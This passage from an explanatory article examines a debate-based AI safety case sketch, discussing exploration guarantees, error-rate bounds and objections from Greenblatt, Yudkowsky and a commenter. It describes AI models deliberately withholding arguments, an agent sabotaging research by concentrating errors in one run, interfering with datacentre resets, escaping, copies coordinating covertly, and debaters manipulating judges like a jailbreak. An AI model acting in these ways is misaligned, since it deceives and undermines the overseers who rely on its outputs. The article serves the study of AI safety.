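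Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing the proposer and training its opponent further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing close to its best. But the reward might also hold steady because the opponent is holding back too, or because the judge is at fault. For instance, when Google DeepMind trained a critic against a fixed proposer, the critic improved only slowly at leading the judge to the right verdict. A similar result in a safety test would look reassuring even if the judge were the problem.

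Researchers could also build models that deliberately withhold arguments, then test which training methods bring those arguments out. This would at least show which methods fail. A method that works on these models might still fail on one that learned to withhold arguments by itself and does so more subtly.

The remaining proposals are to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or to look inside the network. One is to search the network's weights for signs that some extra training data would raise the reward by an unusual amount, which would suggest the model has been leaving something out. In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI says it strongly expects exploration guarantees to need new techniques that look inside the network. If so, debate can't provide the whole safety case, because checking the search would be a separate research problem.

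### Why one mistake must not be enough

Even if every premise about training holds, some answers will be wrong. The sketch therefore covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if the model had chosen it to do as much harm as possible.

If c is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between training updates, and T is the total number of decisions, their limit on the total loss is of order

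c × k × √T + c × ε′ × T.

The first term covers bad behaviour that training corrects after a delay, and the second covers errors that debate never catches. Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, the model makes a million decisions, and ε′ is 0.1%. With an update after every ten decisions, the two terms come to $1 million and $100,000, ignoring constants, compared with $100 million if every decision were as bad as possible. With an update after every 1,000 decisions, the first term alone reaches $100 million, which is no better than the worst case, so the safety argument depends on frequent updates.

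For research sabotage, the argument is about how many bad actions it takes to produce a seriously false paper that also gets past the checker. The sketch gives no number. Suppose it takes 50, the agent performs 10,000 actions in each run, and the company will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of sabotage per run. The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how the errors fall:

| How the errors fall | Highest tolerable error rate |
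|---|---|
| Independently of each other | About 0.3%, or 31 errors in an average run |
| Possibly all in the same few runs | 0.0005%, or one error in 20 runs on average |

A model sabotaging a paper would concentrate its errors in one run, so it is safer to plan for the second row unless training can interrupt a burst of errors in time. The theorem behind prover–estimator debate limits only the average error rate. With the stability parameter at 4 and three rounds, as in the earlier example, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of 0.3% only if its conditions failed on at most one question in about 430,000. To guarantee 0.0005%, they could fail on at most one question in 256 million.

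If a single bad action were enough, the same agent with an error rate of 0.1% would take one in almost every run. Even at one error in a million actions, about one run in 100 would include a bad action. So the argument doesn't extend to, say, an agent with direct control over a power grid.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. But copies of one model might coordinate without contact because they reason in the same way. The agent might also interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues identify three dangers: sabotage, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. They leave the arguments about the last two for others to write.

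One idea for high-stakes settings is for the model to propose many possible actions and put them through debate before carrying any out, so that training happens on proposals instead of real mistakes. This might help keep the error rate down, but it wouldn't by itself make a setting safe if a single error could be disastrous.

### How far the argument is from working

Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument "is not that strong with current techniques", but they think incremental progress is possible and valuable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks existing debate schemes need substantial new ideas. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch depends on exploration guarantees that nobody knows how to provide, and they expect to need new techniques for them. The sketch also cites Greenblatt's writing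 on countermeasures to exploration hacking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is much more pessimistic. In August 2026 he debated Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligent systems to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

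Yudkowsky's point applies to safety cases in general, because somebody has to check the argument and be able to stop the company if it fails. An older objection of his, from *AGI Ruin* (2022), applies to debate in particular. He argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs could reason about each other's code and cooperate, so setting them against each other would stop working. The sketch doesn't refute this objection. It covers only models that are not extremely superhuman, and the objection gets stronger beyond that limit.

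Irving has replied more fully to a different objection. A commenter on the sketch worried that debates would ask human judges questions unlike any they had considered before. The judges might give confused answers, or need far more time for philosophical thought than training allows. A debater might also find a strange input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a model. The search makes this more likely, since it rewards debaters for finding whatever sways the judge.

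Irving broadly agreed. His proposed remedy assumes that people are usually right on ordinary questions. The debate protocol would then report uncertainty whenever a new class of problems led to questions too different from ordinary ones. In his example, physicists knew the range of speeds and sizes over which they had tested Newton's laws before anyone had relativity or quantum theory. A debater could therefore argue that those laws don't settle a question if answering it means applying them outside that range. The judge can follow this argument without understanding the better theory.

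The commenter doubted that philosophy works like this. People tend to accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them, and formal theories that looked good at first have often turned out to be flawed. It may also be impossible to say exactly where such a theory stops being reliable. Irving thought people often see the limits of an old theory long before they find a replacement, but he wasn't confident that this would be enough.

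Reporting uncertainty also limits what people can get from the AI. In the physics example, the AI might know the better theory, but people could use only the answers the old one supports. Irving accepts that this is tolerable only if good but imperfect answers are enough. If AI systems are competing and the better theory gives one of them a decisive advantage, a developer whose system declines to answer may lose to one whose system answers.
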